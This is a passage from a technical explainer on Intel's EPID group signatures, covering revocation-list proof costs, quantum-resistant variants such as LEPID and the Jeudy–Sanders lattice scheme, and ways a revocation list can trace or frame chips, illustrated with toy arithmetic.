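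The computing time changes less. The chip needs about two exponentiations per entry and the verifier one, counted in the same way as for the 2010 version of EPID. These counts are the same as in that version when the chip combines its proofs. The construction relies on the assumptions behind the EPID signature and on the further assumption that the Dodis–Yampolskiy function is pseudorandom.

### Succinct proofs over the whole list

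So far, every proof that works from signatures alone and has no deadline has grown in proportion to n. A succinct proof, often called a SNARK, avoids this. The chip runs a program that compares its secret with every entry, then proves that it ran the program correctly and found no match. The proof can be far smaller than the list, and checking it can be much faster than running the comparison.

SNARKBlock, which Rosenberg, Maller and Miers presented in 2022, applies this to blocklists for websites. It divides the list into chunks, and the user makes one proof per chunk. At log-in, the user combines these into a single proof, which also shows that they all use the same secret. The size of the combined proof and the time to verify it grow with the logarithm of the list length, so doubling the list adds a fixed amount to each.

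The user still has to process the whole list at least once, and proving a comparison takes far more computation than making it. But if a chunk has not changed, the user can disguise its old proof and reuse it. When the site adds entries at the end of the list, the user only has to create a proof for the new part.

Preparing the chunks in the background would be hard for a small security chip. A laptop can do it, but the computation requires the secret key f, which is supposed to stay inside the chip. Letting the host computer do it would expose f to anyone who controls the host.

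SNARKBlock's underlying proof system also requires a trusted setup, in which someone generates public parameters from secret random numbers and then destroys them. Anyone who kept the secret numbers could forge proofs, including proofs for revoked keys. Jeudy and Sanders considered succinct proofs for their quantum-resistant version of EPID but chose another method because succinct proofs have their "own downsides".

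For chips whose keys someone may have extracted, batching and Sanders's construction are the easiest to adopt, since they keep EPID's tags and its form of revocation. They reduce the work for each entry, but the total still grows in proportion to the length of the list. Even with the full 64% saving, a chip could take 72 seconds instead of 200 to prove non-revocation against a list of 20,000 entries.

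In the table, n is the list length, w is the number of recent sessions a user must account for, m is the number of revoked chips, and d is the number of entries added since the chip's last update. Each cost grows in proportion to the quantity shown.

| Design | Proof size | Chip's work | Verifier's work | Reported figures | What the operator must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPID and BLAC | n | n | n | BLAC with 400 entries: user 0.73 s, verifier 0.46 s | Slow attestation with long lists |
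| PEREA | w | w · d, plus a quick scan of the list | w | Verifier 4.4 s with w = 10 | No revocation after w more sessions |
| Accumulator of identifiers | Constant | d | Constant | – | Someone must know the revoked chip's identifier |
| Tokens | None | None | m, or constant with a shared base | – | An authority that can trace every chip |
| BLACRONYM | n | n | n | 64% less work for the chip, 95% less for the verifier | An extra round of messages, or longer random numbers |
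| Sanders's construction | n | n | n | About 298 bits per entry instead of 894 | One more cryptographic assumption |
| SNARKBlock | log n | n at first, then only the changed chunks | log n | – | A trusted setup and a powerful prover that knows the key |

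## The cost of quantum-resistant versions

EPID hides a chip's secret f in an exponent. The batched proofs and Sanders's construction keep EPID's tags, so they hide f the same way, and all of them fail if someone can compute discrete logarithms. In 1994 Peter Shor described an algorithm that would compute them efficiently on a large quantum computer. Such a machine would find f from a full-size tag about as easily as anyone can get 7 from (2, 13) in the toy group.

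The zero-knowledge proofs in the signature do not prevent this. They reveal nothing more about f, but the tag alone determines f because only one exponent takes B to K.

### What a quantum computer would expose

With a quantum computer, anyone who had stored attestations could recover f from each tag and group the signatures by chip, including signatures made decades before the computer existed. If the issuer had kept the value K that each chip gave on joining, it could also recover f from K and match every stored signature to a particular machine. If each chip chose a new f when re-keying, outsiders could link only the signatures that a chip made within one group.

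A quantum computer would also make forgery easy. In the 2010 version of EPID, the issuer's secret key is the discrete logarithm of a value in the group's public key. An attacker with a quantum computer could compute that key and certify any number of invented secrets without access to a chip. Revocation would be useless, because the attacker could switch to a new secret whenever the manager added one of the attacker's signatures to the revocation list. Boneh, Eskandarian and Fisch (2019), in *Post-quantum EPID Signatures from Symmetric Primitives*, warn that this would break a hardware enclave's security "in the worst possible way".

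Forgery becomes possible only once someone has a quantum computer that can break the scheme, so an operator can prevent it by replacing the scheme before then. But the replacement won't protect the anonymity of signatures that others have already stored. An operator who wants today's attestations to stay anonymous for decades therefore needs quantum-resistant tags now.

### Tags from hash functions and block ciphers

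Boneh and colleagues built the first quantum-resistant EPID from hash functions and block ciphers, which researchers believe quantum computers cannot break efficiently. The chip picks a random number r and computes F(f, r), where F is a function whose outputs look random to anyone who doesn't know the secret f. The pair (r, F(f, r)) replaces the tag (B, K).

For each list entry, the chip computes F(f, ri) from the listed random number ri and proves that the result differs from the listed value. Revealing the result would make the chip traceable, as it would in EPID, so the chip proves the whole comparison with a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof. This method needs no masking, but the proof grows with the number of multiplications in the computation, and each entry adds another evaluation of F. To limit the proof's size, Boneh and colleagues use LowMC, a cipher designed to need few multiplications.

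The chip must also prove that it holds a certificate signed by the group manager, and checking the manager's signature inside the proof takes up most of the space. Boneh and colleagues report in their slides that in a group of 2^30 (about a billion) chips, each signature a chip produces takes 217 MB, which they call "way too big".

Their second design relies on the fact that every SGX attestation went through Intel anyway. The manager puts all the chips' credentials in a Merkle tree, which uses hashes to condense them into a single value, the root. The manager then signs the root, and the verifier checks that signature outside the proof, so the chip only has to prove that its credential is in the tree. This reduces the chip's signature to 3.45 MB for a group of a million chips and 5.05 MB for a billion. The billion-chip figure rises to 9.89 MB if the security proof must also cover attackers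 who evaluate the hash function on a quantum computer.

The tree changes whenever a chip joins, so every other chip needs an updated credential. Jeudy and Sanders question whether such a group needs EPID's form of revocation, since the manager could use these frequent updates to exclude revoked chips. As with re-keying, each chip would then have to prove that it produced none of the signatures on the revocation list at every update instead of at every attestation.

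They also point out that the 2019 paper does not say how the list affects signature size. Boneh and colleagues argue that a signature of several megabytes is acceptable when an attestation precedes a large transfer, such as a film. That argument applies to Brickell and Li's piracy example but not to a chip that attests every few seconds.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) proposed a more efficient hash-based scheme for groups of up to 2^60 chips. According to Jeudy and Sanders, its signatures are about 11.8 MB with 1,000 entries on the revocation list, and signing takes close to 90 seconds. About 1 MB of the signature does not depend on the list, so each entry adds roughly 11 KB.

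### Hiding a secret in noise

The other quantum-resistant schemes use lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. To make a tag, the chip multiplies a random base a by its secret s and adds a small random error e, called noise, to hide the secret. It publishes the result, a·s + e.

For example, let all arithmetic be modulo 10,007, and let the revoked chip's secret be 5. With the base 4,321 and an error of 2, the chip computes 4,321 · 5 + 2 = 21,607, which reduces to 1,593. The list entry is (4321, 1593). Without the error, anyone could divide the second number by the first and get the secret.

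With single numbers, an attacker can try every small error. Real schemes use polynomials instead, with a separate error for each coefficient. Jeudy and Sanders use polynomials with 2,048 coefficients and errors between −5 and 5, which leaves far too many combinations to try. Anonymity relies on the "learning with errors" assumption that nobody can efficiently distinguish such tags from random values, even with a quantum computer.

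As in EPID, the chip cannot just apply its own secret to the listed base. An honest chip with secret 3 would compute 4,321 · 3, which is 2,956 modulo 10,007. With errors of 1 and −2, it would send 2,957 today and 2,954 next month. These answers are so close that a verifier can tell they came from the same chip.

### LEPID and its 836 MB starting point

El Kassem, Fiolhais and colleagues, in *A Lattice-based Enhanced Privacy ID*, solve this problem by adapting the masking in Brickell and Li's 2007 protocol. Their scheme is called LEPID. For each entry, the chip multiplies the listed base and the listed tag by the same small secret number and adds new errors. It then applies its own secret to the masked base. In the example, with a multiplier of 2 and errors of 1 or −1, the two chips get these values:

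| | Honest chip, secret 3 | Revoked chip, secret 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked base, 2 · 4,321 + 1 | 8,643 | 8,643 |
| Masked tag, 2 · 1,593 − 1 | 3,185 | 3,185 |
| Masked base times own secret, plus 1 | 5,916 | 3,188 |
| Distance between the last two | 2,731 | 3 |

The verifier rejects the chip if the distance is small, so a revoked chip could avoid rejection by adding an error of 2,000 instead of 1. To prevent this, each chip must prove for every entry that it formed all three values correctly and that its multiplier and errors were small. These numbers have to stay secret, so each entry adds more of them to the zero-knowledge proof.

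El Kassem and colleagues measured LEPID on a desktop processor running at 3.3 GHz:

| List length n | Signature | Signing time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 836 MB | 361 s | 114 s |
| 100 | 838 MB | 371 s | 117 s |
| 500 | 845 MB | 372 s | 119 s |
| 1,000 | 854 MB | 374 s | 121 s |

The revocation list accounts for only about 2% of the largest signature, and each entry adds 18 KB. Nearly all the rest is the proof that the chip belongs to the group, which the signature must include even when the manager has revoked nobody.

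Even this 18 KB is probably too low for a secure version. The non-revocation proof in El Kassem and colleagues' signing procedure uses a single challenge with only 1,024 possible values, so a revoked chip could pass by guessing it in about a thousand attempts. The usual remedy is to repeat the proof, and about 13 repetitions would give 128-bit security. The 18 KB covers nine polynomials, too few for that many repetitions, so a secure version would need several times as much space per entry.

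### One token for the whole list

Jeudy and Sanders released their design in July 2025 and published it at Eurocrypt 2026. They considered the more efficient classical proofs, including Camenisch and Shoup's and Sanders's from 2022, but concluded that these do not seem to carry over to lattices. They instead looked for a way to take most of the masking out of the zero-knowledge proof.

Two changes make this possible. A hash function chooses the multipliers, so the verifier can recompute them and the chip doesn't have to prove anything about them. The chip also sends a single noisy value, the token t, from which the verifier can work out the chip's answer to every entry.

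To turn one token into many answers, Jeudy and Sanders use Falcon, a quantum-resistant signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST chose to standardise in 2022. A Falcon public key h has a secret trapdoor. Given any target u, the trapdoor's owner can find two small values, x1 and x2, such that x1 + x2·h = u. They call this pair a short preimage of u. Finding one without the trapdoor is infeasible with full-size parameters.

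An attestation then works as follows:

1. The chip makes its own tag from a new base and its secret s.
2. It generates a new Falcon key h and computes the token t = h·s + e′, where e′ is a small error.
3. For each entry (ai, tagi), it hashes values from its own signature together with values from the entry to get a small multiplier γi. It multiplies the listed base by γi to get the target ui.
4. It uses the trapdoor to find a short preimage of ui and sends the second part, x2.
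5. It proves in zero knowledge that the issuer certified s, and that it used s with small errors in both the tag and the token.

For each entry, the verifier recomputes γi and ui, derives x1 from x2, and checks that x1 and x2 are both small. It then calculates x2·t − γi·tagi and rejects the chip if the result is small.

This works because x2·t is close to ui·s, the answer the chip would have given for the masked base. The listed tag multiplied by γi is close to ui times the revoked chip's secret. If the two secrets are equal, the large parts cancel and only noise remains.

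In the example, let the hash give a multiplier of 3. The target is 3 · 4,321, which leaves 2,956. Suppose the Falcon key is h = 3,282. The chip finds x1 = −4 and x2 = 7, since 7 · 3,282 leaves 2,960. With an error of 1 in the token, the verifier gets:

| | Honest chip, secret 3 | Revoked chip, secret 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Token t = 3,282 · secret + 1 | 9,847 | 6,404 |
| 7 · t | 8,887 | 4,800 |
| 3 · 1,593, from the list | 4,779 | 4,779 |
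| Difference | 4,108 | 21 |

A chip needs a new Falcon key for every signature, because reusing the public key h would identify the chip. It also cannot save space by sending the trapdoor instead of all the x2 values. Jeudy and Sanders explain that a verifier with the trapdoor could find a short preimage of 1 and use it to turn the token into s plus a small error.

Requiring x1 and x2 to be small stops a revoked chip from cheating. If the chip could send an x2 of any size, the leftover noise would be large and the chip would look unrevoked.

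The toy version's multipliers are single public numbers, so a verifier can link two signatures from the same chip. Suppose the chip answers the same entry twice, with multipliers 3 and 5. If the verifier multiplies the first answer by 5 and the second by 3, both results are close to 15 · 4,321 · s. The full scheme prevents this by using a pair of polynomials for each base and each multiplier, so the multipliers no longer cancel.

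### When a difference counts as small

In the full scheme, the difference is a polynomial with 2,048 coefficients, each between about −27.7 billion and 27.7 billion. The verifier rejects the chip only if every coefficient is within 26.4 billion of zero. This bound covers 95% of the possible range. Jeudy and Sanders prove that a revoked chip's noise never exceeds it, as long as the chip's zero-knowledge proof is sound.

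For an unrevoked chip, the coefficients are effectively random. Each has about a 95% chance of falling within the limit, but the chance that all 2,048 do is less than one in 2^140. An unrevoked chip therefore almost never fails by accident, even with 1,000 entries on the revocation list.

Jeudy and Sanders leave such a narrow margin to save space. A wider one would require a larger modulus, which would make every coefficient longer. The larger modulus would also make the learning-with-errors problem easier, so the polynomials would need more coefficients to keep the scheme secure.

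### How large the signatures and lists become

The signature has a fixed part of about 118 KB, regardless of the list's length. The zero-knowledge proof takes up 73 KB of this, and the token, the Falcon key, the tag and some related values take up the other 45 KB. Each list entry adds an x2 of 5.31 KB, so the signature grows linearly with n. It is around 170 KB with ten entries and 5.3 MB with 1,000. Beyond 22 entries, the list accounts for more than half of the signature's size.

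| Scheme | Signature with an empty list | Added per entry | Signature with 1,000 entries | Signing time with 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical EPID, as Intel stores it | 360 bytes | 160 bytes | 160 KB | At most 10 s |
| LEPID, by El Kassem and colleagues | 836 MB | 18 KB | 854 MB | 374 s |
| Hash-based, by Chen, Dong and colleagues | About 1 MB | About 11 KB | 11.8 MB | Close to 90 s |
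| Lattice-based, by Jeudy and Sanders | 118 KB | 5.31 KB | 5.3 MB | Not measured |

Jeudy and Sanders say their signatures are about 160 times smaller than LEPID's with 1,000 entries. Judging by El Kassem and colleagues' measurements, most of that reduction comes from replacing LEPID's 836 MB membership proof with one adapted from an anonymous credential scheme in *Practical Post-Quantum Signatures for Privacy* (2024), although Jeudy and Sanders name the non-revocation proof as the main source of LEPID's inefficiency. The non-revocation proof shrinks from 18 KB to 5.31 KB per entry, a factor of about 3.4, or more if LEPID's proof needs repeating.

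Each revocation-list entry adds 34 times as many bytes to a quantum-resistant signature as to a classical EPID signature. The factor rises to 85 against methods that send only one group element per entry, assuming that element takes 64 bytes.

The revocation list grows even more. Jeudy and Sanders report only the size of signatures, but the size of the list can be calculated from their parameters. Each entry contains a 32-byte seed and three polynomials, each with 2,048 coefficients of 36 bits. An entry therefore takes up 27,680 bytes, compared with 128 in Intel's format, and is about five times as large as the chip's response to it.

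| List length n | Classical list | Classical signature | Jeudy–Sanders list | Jeudy–Sanders signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 KB | 2 KB | 270 KB | 172 KB |
| 200 | 26 KB | 32 KB | 5.3 MB | 1.2 MB |
| 1,000 | 128 KB | 160 KB | 26 MB | 5.3 MB |
| 20,000 | 2.6 MB | 3.2 MB | 528 MB | 104 MB |

An operator could send the chip only part of each list entry. When signing, the chip uses only the seed and one of the three polynomials, because the verifier makes the comparison with the listed tag. Sending only those parts would reduce the chip's download to about a third, or roughly 9 MB for 1,000 entries. The verifier still needs the full list, but it can keep a copy and fetch only new entries.

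At these sizes, Jeudy and Sanders estimate that breaking anonymity would take about 2^141 steps, but the estimate leaves out a loss in their proof that grows with the number of chips. For the 2^32 chips they allow, including the loss would reduce the guarantee to about 2^109 steps. Leaving it out is common practice, and no known attack exploits it, but an operator who wanted the full guarantee would need larger parameters. The proof also treats the hash as an ordinary random function, without the allowance for quantum attackers that nearly doubled the size of Boneh and colleagues' signatures.

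### Speed is still an estimate

Jeudy and Sanders left implementing their scheme to future work, and no implementation seems to have been published yet. They expect the scheme to be faster than the hash-based schemes, because proving non-revocation takes one Falcon key generation and one Falcon signature per entry, and researchers have already shown that the building blocks of the membership proof are efficient.

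Existing Falcon timings are only a rough guide, however. Standard Falcon uses polynomials with 512 or 1,024 coefficients and a 14-bit modulus, whereas this scheme needs 2,048 coefficients and a 36-bit modulus. Falcon users normally keep one key for a long time, but here the chip must generate a new one for each attestation. Falcon signing also normally relies on floating-point arithmetic, which many small security chips do not support in hardware.

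As in classical EPID, the chip can do much of this work in advance, here by generating the Falcon key and finding the preimages for the current list. For each attestation it prepares, it has to store 5.31 KB per list entry, or about 1 MB for a list of 200 entries.

The sizes may still fall. Jeudy and Sanders note that their method would work with other lattice trapdoors, and that a smaller modulus would shrink every entry. *A Framework for Efficient Enhanced Privacy ID from Group Actions* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) builds EPID on group actions rather than on lattices or hash functions alone. Cryptographers also study this family of mathematical problems as a defence against quantum computers.

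## What the list can reveal about chips that are not revoked

Each time an unrevoked chip attests, it applies its secret f to bases that someone else put on the signature revocation list and sends masked results to a verifier. Brickell and Li write that an owner whose chip is not on the list is "assured that nobody can trace him", not even the issuer or the revocation manager. Their proof supports this under certain conditions, several of which depend on how the operator makes and distributes the list.

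### The anonymity game

In their 2010 paper, Brickell and Li define anonymity through a game between an attacker and a challenger who operates the honest chips:

1. The attacker acts as the issuer. It creates the group's keys and admits chips to the group.
2. The attacker can ask any chip to sign any message against a list of its choice. It assembles the list from signatures the chips have made and signatures it has computed itself. It can also demand a chip's secret key.
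3. The attacker names two chips whose keys it has not taken, a message and a list. The challenger secretly picks one of the two at random and returns that chip's signature.
4. The attacker can ask more questions, then guesses which chip signed.

The scheme is anonymous if every efficient attacker has at most a negligible advantage over blind guessing, which wins half the time. Because the attacker holds the issuing key throughout, a scheme that meets this definition keeps chips anonymous even to their issuer.

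The attacker may never take either candidate's key, though, since anyone who knows f can identify the signatures made with it. The list in step 3 may not contain a signature by either candidate, because a chip refuses to sign when one of its own signatures is on the list, and the refusal would identify it. For the same reason, the attacker may not put the challenger's signature on a list in step 4 and ask the two candidates to sign again.

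The game also assumes that lists consist of signatures, not bare tags, and that the two candidates share a group public key and answer the same list. If an operator departs from any of these assumptions, the proof no longer applies.

Ishida, Sakai and colleagues (2019) showed in *Proper Usage of the Group Signature Scheme in ISO/IEC 20008-2* that a standardised group signature scheme is not anonymous in the Bellare–Shi–Zhang model, the standard model for group signatures. They say that Intel's EPID derives from this scheme in practice. Their result does not contradict Brickell and Li's proof, which covers a different but closely related scheme and uses a different definition of anonymity.

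### What a refusal gives away

When a chip does not sign, the verifier cannot be sure why, because a machine without a valid key would also fail to answer. But if the same machine attested successfully an hour earlier, the chip must have made one of the signatures on the list.

Anyone who can list an old signature from an uncompromised chip can therefore test whether a particular chip made it. Suppose a company has kept an anonymous attestation that came with a complaint, and a customer later logs in by name from a machine that can attest. The company lists the old attestation's tag and asks the machine to sign. If the machine does not sign, the company knows the complaint came from that machine.

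A verifier who is free to choose its own lists can search many signatures this way. Suppose it has stored eight, and one of them came from the machine it is now talking to:

1. It lists signatures 1 to 4. The chip refuses, so it made one of these.
2. It lists signatures 1 and 2. The chip signs, so it made 3 or 4.
3. It lists signature 3. The chip signs, so it made 4.

Each challenge halves the candidates, so m stored signatures take about log2 m challenges, or 10 for 1,024 signatures and 20 for a million. The lists also halve, so the whole search involves only about m entries. At Brickell and Li's timings, a search through 1,024 signatures would take the chip at most about ten seconds. The verifier has to know that the same machine is answering each time, which it does within a single connection or login.

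EPID prevents the search by having the chip check the manager's signature on the list, so the verifier can send only lists that the manager has issued. A manager who colludes with the verifier could still sign any list the verifier requests, and the chip could not detect this.

A verifier can also exploit old lists, though to a lesser extent, because the manager's signature on them remains valid. If a chip signs against version 11 but refuses version 12, it made one of the signatures added in version 12. A verifier with an archive of 1,000 versions could find the version where the refusals start in about ten challenges. This works only on chips that the manager has listed, but some of those may be honest chips listed by mistake. A chip can prevent it by remembering the highest version number it has seen and rejecting any lower one.

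The way a chip refuses can also reveal where in the list it found a match. If it checks the entries in order and stops at the first match, the delay before the refusal indicates how far it got. A chip that saves memory by sending each non-revocation proof before it reads the next entry would reveal the matching entry exactly, because the proofs would stop there. It is safer for the chip to test its secret against the whole list before it sends anything. With the 2010 proofs, this adds an exponentiation per entry, because the chip otherwise gets the test result without extra computation.

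Signing anyway would be worse than refusing, because it would reveal which signature on the list the chip had made. In the 2007 protocol, V equals W only at that signature's entry, so the proof fails there. A refusal reveals only that the chip made at least one of the signatures on the list.

An owner can at least detect the search if the chip reports matches. If the chip also stops answering that verifier after its first refusal, the verifier can no longer search by halving. To be sure of identifying the right signature, the verifier would have to list its stored signatures one at a time, which could take nearly m challenges instead of log2 m.

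### Lists and groups that single out a chip

A successful proof also reveals that the new signature and every listed signature came from different keys. The verifier needs to know this, and in a large group it excludes only the revoked chips from the anonymity set. The set can shrink much further if chips sign against different lists.

A signature verifies only against the list the chip used, and in Intel's format it also contains the list's version number. The verifier learns nothing from this if it supplied the list itself. But Intel has the issuer make the list available to chips too, and a chip might fetch it directly to prepare proofs in advance. Suppose 9,800 unrevoked chips share a group, and all but 12 have fetched version 31. The other 12 have been switched off for a month and still have version 30. A verifier that accepts version 30 knows that any signature made against it came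 from one of these 12.

A dishonest manager could create such differences on purpose. It could give each chip a copy with a different version number or, less conspicuously, keep the number the same and vary the entries. Brickell and Li observe that a malicious issuer can always admit members it controls, sign with their keys and revoke them later. By including or leaving out each of 20 such dummy signatures, the manager can make 2^20 different lists, enough to give each of a million chips its own. Every copy has a valid signature from the manager, and no honest chip appears on any copy. But a verifier who works with the manager can tell from each signature which copy the chip had, and therefore which chip it was.

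Brickell and Li's 2007 proof leaves this out because it assumes that revocation messages reach everyone over a broadcast channel. An operator can approximate such a channel by publicly posting each numbered version of the list, so that owners can compare their copies. Two different lists with the same number and valid signatures would prove that the manager had cheated.

Groups raise the same problem, because the verifier must know which group a chip belongs to. An issuer could put a single chip in its own group, which would make all that chip's signatures linkable. The anonymity game does not cover this case, because both candidates join under the same public key. The chip can't count the other members of its group, so its owner has to trust the issuer or find other owners whose chips use the same key.

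### Entries made from an honest chip's tag

The attacks so far need either a refusal or different lists for different chips. With the 2007 protocol, someone who can put a badly formed entry on the list can trace a chip that passes every check, even when every chip gets the same list.

Suppose an attacker has an old signature by an honest chip, with the tag (B, K). The attacker picks a number d and gets the manager to add (B, K·B^d) to the revocation list. Since K is B^f, the second element is B^(f+d), which is the value a chip with secret f + d would have produced. The honest chip's secret is f, so it finds no match and signs.

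For this entry the target computes U = B^x, V = (K·B^d)^x and W = U^f. V and W differ, so the target passes. But V = B^(x·f + x·d) = W·U^d, and the attacker knows d, so they can check whether V equals W·U^d. This equation holds for the target whatever the value of x, and for no other chip.

In the toy group modulo 23, let the target's secret be 3 and its old tag (4, 18). With d = 1, the attacker lists (4, 3), since 18 · 4 leaves 3. If x = 2, the target and another honest chip send these values:

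| | Target, f = 3 | Another chip, f = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-test: 4^f, compared with 3 | 18, no match | 12, no match |
| U = 4^2 | 16 | 16 |
| V = 3^2 | 9 | 9 |
| W = U^f | 2 | 6 |
| Are V and W different? | Yes, the chip passes | Yes, the chip passes |
| W · U | 9, the same as V | 4, not the same as V |

Both chips get service, and neither owner notices anything. But the attacker can recognise every signature the target makes while the entry stays on the list. This contradicts the assurance that nobody can trace a chip that does not find itself on the list.

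The attack is also quicker than searching by refusals. An attacker with 1,024 stored signatures can put an altered tag from each on the revocation list, and a single attestation shows which of the 1,024 came from the chip.

Remembering old bases would not protect the target, because the attacker can raise both elements of the entry to a random power y. This gives a new base, and the test V = W·U^d still works. If d is large and random, nobody else can run the test or tell the entry from a genuine one.

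In the 2007 scheme, the issuer can make an entry without an old signature, using the value K that a chip gave when it joined. Such an entry would make that chip's machine traceable from its first attestation.

### How the 2007 rules deal with bad entries

Brickell and Li's argument that W is safe to reveal requires the listed exponent to be either uniformly random or known to the verifier. In the attack, the exponent is f + d, where f belongs to the signing chip and d is a number the attacker chose. The attacker doesn't know f + d, but it is uniformly random because f is, so on a literal reading the condition still holds. But the proof replaces V and W with unrelated random elements, which is valid only if the listed exponent is independent of f. In the attack it isn't, because the two differ by d.

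The manager is supposed to keep such entries off the list by verifying each signature first. This works because a valid signature contains a proof that its maker knows the exponent in the tag. To sign for (B, K·B^d), the attacker would have to know f + d, and could then subtract d to get f. Brickell and Li say their security proof requires this check, and that the check constrains even a malicious issuer.

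They also state that honest chips stay anonymous if the adversary has corrupted the revocation manager, but their model has no manager. Everyone receives the complete signature behind each revocation, verifies it and keeps their own list. A real chip that receives only bare pairs with the manager's signature is in a weaker position, because it has to trust that the manager verified the signatures behind them.

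One proposed remedy for a manager whom people do not fully trust is to publish the complete signature for each entry. In Intel's format, the basic signature already contains the tag, so an entry would grow from 128 bytes to 352, and a list of 200 entries from 26 KB to about 70 KB. Each entry needs to be checked only once, when it is new, and the check takes three exponentiations and a pairing.

Brickell and Li leave this checking to the verifiers. In a tracing attack, however, the chip is at risk and a verifier may be working with the manager. The chip or its owner could do the checking instead, or leave it to an outside auditor. One honest auditor is enough for the whole group, as long as all the chips use the list that the auditor saw.

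Publishing signatures also weakens privacy. Nobody can verify a signature without the message, so the manager would also have to publish what the chip attested, such as its configuration at the time. If someone reports an honest chip by mistake, that information becomes public too.

### Which proofs resist a bad entry

The Camenisch–Shoup proof stops this attack without any check on the list. Brickell and Li suggest this proof for the 2010 scheme, and Intel's software appears to use it. For each entry, the chip sends a single value, C = (Bi^f / Ki)^r, with a fresh random r. For the entry (B, K·B^d), the part in brackets is 1/B^d when the target signs. The attacker can compute 1/B^d but doesn't know r, and raising 1/B^d to a random power gives a random element of the group.

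In the example, the target gets 18/3 = 6 and, with r = 2, sends 6^2 = 13. The other chip gets 12/3 = 4 and, with r = 9, would also send 4^9 = 13. Every value other than 1 is equally likely from either chip, so C does not help the attacker distinguish them. Neither does the rest of the proof, because it is zero-knowledge.

This protection depends on a separate r for each entry. The batched version that Henry and Goldberg proposed for blocklists uses a single r for the whole list, which lets an attacker identify the target with two bad entries made from the same tag. If the attacker makes the entries with d = 1 and d = 2, the target's C2 is always the square of its C1. For example, if the entries are (4, 3) and (4, 12) and r = 2, the target sends C1 = 13 and C2 = 8, and 8 is 13^2 modulo 23. A chip with f = 7 sends 2 and 3, and 3 is not the square of 2.

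Batching therefore makes valid entries necessary again. An operator who wants the shorter proofs needs a trustworthy party to verify the signatures behind the list. Tracing is less of a concern with separate Camenisch–Shoup proofs. Under either choice, a malicious manager can still list an honest chip's real tag and watch for the refusal.

### Revoking an honest chip with a tag it never made

A list of bare tags also makes it easier to frame a chip, because the attacker needs to forge only a tag rather than a whole signature. As Jeudy and Sanders mention, revocation uses only part of each signature, and in EPID that part is the tag.

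An attacker who has a genuine tag from someone else's chip can easily make another that the chip never produced, without learning f. If (B, K) is the genuine tag, then (B^y, K^y) also matches the chip for any y, because raising B^y to the power f gives K^y. For example, an attacker can use y = 2 to turn the tag (4, 18) into (16, 2). This matches the chip with f = 3, since 16^3 leaves a remainder of 2.

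The attacker could also submit the original signature, which is valid. But that signature comes with its message, and a manager who looks at the evidence may see an ordinary bank login. A fabricated tag has no history, so the attacker can invent any account of how it was used. A manager who verifies the complete signature will reject the fabricated tag, because the attacker can't produce the proof of knowledge that goes with it.

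The 2010 definition of security does not fully rule out framing, because it does not cover a malicious issuer that tries to frame an honest chip. It requires correctness, anonymity and unforgeability. In the unforgeability game, the issuer is honest and the attacker chooses the revocation lists. The attacker wins if it produces a new signature that is valid even though those lists revoke every chip it controls.

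The property that covers this is non-frameability, which requires that an attacker who controls the group manager cannot create a signature that links to an honest member's. *Subversion-Resilient Enhanced Privacy ID* (Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, 2022) takes it from Direct Anonymous Attestation, where it applies to signatures under a named base. This definition covers complete signatures, but a revocation list of bare tags needs a stricter one, under which nobody but the chip can produce even a matching tag.

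The 2007 proof partly addresses this. Brickell and Li show that an adversary who could make a signature with an honest chip's exponent could also compute discrete logarithms. This holds even if the issuer is corrupt. So the scheme resists forged signatures in an honest chip's name, although the 2010 definition doesn't require this. The weakness is in turning a signature into a list entry, because the entry leaves out the proof of knowledge.

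Hashing can close that gap. Suppose every base must be the hash of some string, and the list contains the string instead of the base. An attacker can still compute B^y and K^y, but it can't find a string that hashes to B^y, so the only matching tags it can list are ones the chip made. The tickets in BLAC, the blocklist scheme for websites, have this form. Intel's entries contain the base itself, so a reader of the list can't tell where the base came from.

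No definition can protect a chip whose genuine signature someone reports with false evidence. The scheme still works as designed, but the chip loses its ability to attest because the manager made a bad decision.

### Lists from a malicious source

All remedies that rely on a manager fail if verifiers write their own lists. Jeudy and Sanders consider this a natural use of EPID. A service provider can block a misbehaving user by putting the user's signature on its own list, without coordinating with other providers or asking an authority. They also point out that the original security model does not allow such lists.

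Sanders and Traoré's *EPID with Malicious Revocation* (2021) addressed this mismatch with a security model that, according to Jeudy and Sanders, is stronger than the original and allows malicious revocation lists. The paper also gave an efficient construction that uses classical groups. Jeudy and Sanders proved their own lattice scheme secure in the same model.

In the lattice scheme, a tag is a base multiplied by the secret, plus a small error. Jeudy and Sanders warn that an attacker who can write the list could add an entry that reuses an honest chip's base. The chip's answers to that entry would give the attacker several results for the same base and secret with different errors, which is likely to leak information about the secret.

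Two measures prevent this. The base must be the output of a hash function, so an attacker can't construct one with special properties. The chip can also recognise any hash input it has used before, and aborts if the list contains one.

The same two steps would help the 2007 protocol. Hashed bases would stop an attacker from disguising an old base by raising it to a power. The attacker could still list the old base unchanged with an altered second element, as in the entry (4, 3), but a chip that recognised the base would refuse to sign. To recognise its old bases, a chip wouldn't need to store every string it had used. It could, for example, include in each string a short code that only its secret key can produce, and check the strings on the list for that code.

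Tracing is then no longer silent, because it causes a refusal that the owner can notice. But the refusal also informs the verifier, and a verifier that writes its own lists can use the halving search described above. No cryptographic design can remove this signal entirely, because listing a signature can exclude its maker only if the maker then behaves differently from everyone else. Someone who controls the list can always observe that difference.

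A scheme can therefore promise anonymity against malicious lists only for chips whose own tags and bases are not on them. How much a chip reveals beyond that depends on policy. A chip could limit how many different lists it accepts from one verifier in a day, or require each new list to contain all the entries of the previous one. The second rule stops the halving search, because the verifier can't shorten the list after a refusal and has to add its stored signatures one by one to find the exact match.

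### Chips that leak by accident

In all of these attacks, the chip keeps f secret and follows the protocol. A flaw in the chip's software can break the guarantee even if the list is perfect.

Each signature includes a response of the form s = r + c·f, where r is a random number and c is the challenge. Anyone who learns r can compute f as (s − r)/c. For the toy chip with r = 7, c = 4 and s = 8, this gives 1/4, which is 3 modulo 11. A little information about r from each of many signatures can also be enough to work out f.

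In 2018, *CacheQuote*, by Dall, De Micheli and colleagues, described a weakness of this kind in Intel's EPID code for SGX. The code left traces in the processor's cache, a small fast memory that programs on the same machine share, and an attacker could use the traces to recover a long-term EPID secret. The attacker would also need the challenges and responses from the signatures. Since only Intel could read the quotes in its attestation service, it was best placed to combine them with the traces, although EPID was supposed to hide the machine's identity from Intel as well.

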